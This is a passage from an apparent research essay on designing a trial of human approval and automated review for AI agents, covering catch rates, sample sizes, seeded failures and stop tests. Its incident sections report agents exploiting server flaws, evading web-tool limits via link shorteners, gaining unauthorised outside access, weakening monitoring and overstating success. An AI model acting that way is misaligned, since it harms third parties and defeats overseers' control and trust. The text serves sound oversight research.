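A convincing comparison would report the catch rate and the false-block rate together. Hossain and colleagues reported unsafe and legitimate approvals side by side for this reason, and Yan reported both how much overreach was blocked and how much required work was completed. Neither study could show that the catch rate improved without harming useful work. Yan hadn't set in advance how large a loss would be acceptable. Hossain and colleagues considered a margin of five percentage points, but their estimate of the effect of the statement of consequences ranged from 10.9 points fewer legitimate approvals to 7.5 points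 more, so a loss larger than the margin remained possible. Researchers running a new trial should set the margin before it starts and recruit enough people to test it.

Work completed means tasks finished correctly, with unfinished tasks counted as zero. Time spent should include setting up the controls, answering prompts, waiting, and repairing mistakes. The number of prompts is a poor guide to time spent. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules answered about 40% fewer prompts than people who approved everything, but the estimated saving in total time was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Writing the rules took up much of the time saved by answering fewer prompts. The saving might grow over several weeks, since people write the rules only once.

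The trial would also need separate tests of whether a stop command works. At random moments, the researchers would tell the agent to stop, sometimes in the chat and sometimes with the stop button, and count the actions that still took effect. They should do this in all five groups, because an agent that doesn't need approval for its actions may still stop at once.

Harm to third parties needs its own measure because the user may never hear about it, or may have wanted it. Researchers could log every message, booking and change that affects someone else's account, then ask independent judges and, where possible, the people affected whether each one caused harm. If Andrew had kept quiet about the cancelled gym reservation, only the person who lost the place would have had a reason to report it.

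### Why approval rates and feelings of control won't do

Companies already have approval rates, so it is tempting to use them instead. But if harmful requests are rare, a reviewer's approval rate hardly depends on whether they catch any. The share of requests a reviewer refuses is

p × c + (1 − p) × f,

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-block rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of the rest. With a catch rate of 80%, they approve 96.9% of all requests. With a catch rate of zero, they approve 97.0%. Ordinary variation in the false-block rate would swamp that difference.

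Counting an automated reviewer's refusals has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and takes this as evidence that the system is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But the blocked actions could be mostly harmful or mostly legitimate, and somebody has to review them to find out.

Perceived control is an even worse substitute, as Yan's results showed, because people don't know about the harmful actions they missed. Researchers should still ask people about it, since they may abandon a check that makes them feel powerless, but their answers measure whether they like the arrangement.

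### How many sessions it takes

The standard formula for comparing two groups gives the number of sessions each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of sessions with serious harm in one group and p₂ is the share in the other. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

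If a check reduces harm from 6% of sessions to 3%, the part in square brackets is 0.0564 + 0.0291, or 0.0855. Dividing by 0.03² gives 95, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 745 sessions per group. The same calculation gives about 470,000 sessions per group for a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

| Sessions with serious harm, before | After | Sessions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 745 |
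| 1.9% | 0.95% | 2,440 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 |

The check halves the harm in every row, but detecting this takes more sessions when harm is rarer. When harm is rare, the formula for a halving simplifies to roughly 47 ÷ p₁, so the group with more harm must have about 47 harmful sessions before the trial can reliably detect the difference.

It is hard to know beforehand which row applies. The first row is close to Anthropic's figures for real use, but those figures covered only flagged sessions, so the rates among all sessions are presumably much lower. Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, measured misbehaviour in 8,600 ordinary coding sessions. In the sessions from a public collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission 1.9% of the time and seriously overstated their success 1.8% of the time. In Transluce's own sessions,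 the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. A trial planned around the public figures but run at an organisation like Transluce would record almost none of this misbehaviour, leaving too little to compare.

Real trials need more sessions than the formula gives. Sessions by the same person resemble each other, which multiplies the number needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of sessions per person and r is their correlation. With 20 sessions per person and a modest correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 1.95 times as many. Testing all five comparisons also makes a false positive more likely. A simple remedy is to test each at the 1% level, which replaces 1.96 with 2.58 in the formula and raises the number of sessions needed by about half.

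With both adjustments, detecting a fall from 6% to 3% takes about 10,800 sessions across the five groups, or 540 people with 20 sessions each. That is about half the number of testers Anthropic hired. Detecting a fall from 1.9% to 0.95% would take nearly 1,800 people, which a large company could manage. If serious harm occurs in one session in 10,000, no ordinary trial could detect even a halving of that rate.

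### Planting failures without giving the game away

Real harm is rare, but researchers can seed failures and choose how many to include. A study needs only about 95 seeded failures per group to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, but smaller differences require many more. If automated review caught 89% by itself and 92% with a person's help, showing the improvement would take about 1,500 seeded failures per group.

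If a comparison plants failures too often, people may start looking for them. Unsafe requests were common in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan. Anthropic's test included only one dangerous command per tester, which was more realistic but couldn't show how catching one affects a person immediately afterward.

One solution is to vary how often failures are seeded. A person who answers 100 prompts a day for 20 working days sees 2,000. Researchers would randomly assign some people to get a seeded failure in every 50 prompts (40 in total), others one in every 500 (4 in total), and the rest just one. If the catch rates were 60%, 45% and 35%, the rate in real work, where harmful requests may be rarer still, would probably be 35% or lower. If all three catch rates were similar, the researchers could seed failures often and save a great deal of money. They should also analyse each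 person's first seeded failure separately, since nobody has had a reason to become suspicious by then.

People have to consent to the trial, but warning them that some requests will be fake would make them more alert. Researchers could instead ask them to agree to unspecified tests and explain the tests afterward. If the trial uses people's own work, approving a seeded failure must do no damage. Researchers can ensure this by changing only the text of the prompt, but then people see no consequences and can't learn from the mistake as they would in real life.

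The failures should resemble mistakes agents actually make and vary in how hard they are to spot. Anthropic's staff supplied two good examples. In one, Claude tried to shut down a large number of running jobs at once, which would have destroyed unfinished training on hundreds of computers. In the other, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An attentive person could spot the first mistake from the scale of the command, but would have to compare the role with the request to spot the second.

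The developer of the automated reviewer shouldn't see the seeded failures beforehand, or it could tune the reviewer to them. Apollo Research took this precaution when it tested auto mode for Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the system against one set of attacks, and Apollo then retested it on another set that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

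Seeded failures measure what share of harmful actions a check stops, but not how many the agent attempts. Planning may reduce the attempts without improving the catch rate, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggested. So the trial also has to record every harmful action the agent attempts unprompted, including those that a check blocks. If an agent makes two such attempts per 1,000 sessions, the check misses 40% of them, and each miss costs $5,000, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.4 × 5,000, or $4 per session. This estimate assumes that seeded failures are about as hard to catch as real ones, which the researchers could test whenever a real one occurred.

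### Whose work, for how long, and who runs it

People in the trial should use the agent for their own work, unlike the participants in Anthropic's and Yan's experiments. They might be more careful with their own files at stake, but they might also be in more of a hurry to finish.

The trial should last for weeks, because catch rates fell over a session in Anthropic's experiment but rose after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Weeks of use would also show how many people stop answering prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Participants should be free to do the same, and the researchers should still count those who do in the group they started in. Excluding them would leave only the most conscientious people in the action-approval group and make human approval look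 better than it is.

Half of each group could get training with practice failures and feedback, and half the agents could run on a weaker model. Human approval might help with a weak agent that makes obvious mistakes but not with a strong one whose mistakes are subtle. Research on people working with other kinds of AI suggests that the benefit depends on whether the person or the AI is the better judge. But detecting a difference in benefit between the models takes about four times as many sessions as detecting an overall benefit of the same size, so the researchers might have to test this with seeded failures alone.

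Companies that sell agents shouldn't run the trial alone, but outsiders can't easily run it either because they lack access to the sessions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes a possible compromise, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. A first pilot is under way with OpenAI. The evaluators would test whether automated monitors would notice a misbehaving agent and whether the company would disclose the incident. The proposal deliberately leaves out measures that block actions, so somebody would have to extend it to cover approval prompts.

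The researchers should also register the trial in advance, publicly committing to the outcomes, margins, exclusions and comparisons they will report. With five groups and seven outcomes, they could otherwise find a favourable comparison in almost any data. Yan registered a plan, so readers could see that two of its directional predictions failed. Hossain and colleagues did not register a plan, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

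### What incident reports can add

Incidents show what can go wrong outside an experiment, often in ways researchers wouldn't have thought of. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

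These cases are good models for seeded failures. A link to a shortening service looks trivial in a permission prompt, and a reviewer must know the tool's limits to understand why the agent requested it. The cases also affected outsiders, which supports measuring harm to third parties separately.

These cases can't show how often such things happen or whether human approval would have prevented them. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some of the details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't reconstruct what a reviewer would have seen. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, notes that the company found the cases during a review that began in July, and argues that it didn't know enough about what its software was doing at the time. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations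 until it is confident that it can control the agents. This precaution is sensible, but it restricts what the agents can do rather than having a person check each action.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly someone searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million isn't a useful accident rate, though, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, and an agent could hardly have broken into an outside system without it.

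Reports of successful oversight need the same caution. In a case that AISI (2026) investigated, a human maintainer rejected a harmful contribution by an agent to a real software project, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. SC Media reports that an outsider had warned the maintainer. The case shows that people can stop a harmful agent in practice, but not how often a reviewer would do so without a warning. More such cases wouldn't show this either, unless somebody also counted the harmful contributions that reviewers accepted.

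### Results that would change the answer

The claim that a human in the loop makes agents safer would gain strong support if requiring a person to approve actions or plans led to less severity-weighted harm than no check, and if adding a person to automated review reduced harm further. The benefit would have to last into the fourth week and hold for untrained users. False blocks and lost time would have to stay within the margins set beforehand, because a check can reduce harm just by preventing work. To meet the break-even condition, the harm prevented would have to outweigh the useful actions lost and the attention required.

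If human approval worked better than no check but worse than automated review, it would be a reasonable choice where no good automated reviewer exists, but a poor reason to reject a good one that does. If adding a person to automated review made the system no safer but released many harmless actions that the model had blocked, developers should describe the person's role as helping to get work done.

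A trial could refute the claim by ruling out any benefit large enough to matter. A statistically non-significant result isn't enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose 6% of unchecked sessions involve serious harm, and the researchers decide that a reduction of less than one percentage point wouldn't matter. If approval makes no difference, they need about 8,900 sessions per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger benefit. That is twelve times as many as they need to detect a halving of the harm rate, before adjusting for repeated sessions by the same person. A trial could also refute the claim by finding more harm under human approval than under no check, which might happen if refusals pushed the agent towards more dangerous routes.

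Many possible results would support human approval only under some conditions. Approval might work only with trained overseers, or only with weak models. It might protect the user's own files but not other people's, since the user has less reason to refuse an action that would harm someone else. If people caught most harmful actions in the first week but few in the fourth, that would support using approval for short, risky jobs but not as a permanent safeguard. If people caught harmful steps in plans but not in permission prompts, developers should ask for approval earlier and less often.

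The stop tests and the harm measures could lead to different conclusions. If an agent stopped equally fast in all five groups, having people approve its actions would not have made it more controllable in this sense, even if it made the agent safer. If typed orders often failed but the stop button worked, developers would need to make the button easier to reach, and adding permission prompts wouldn't solve the problem.
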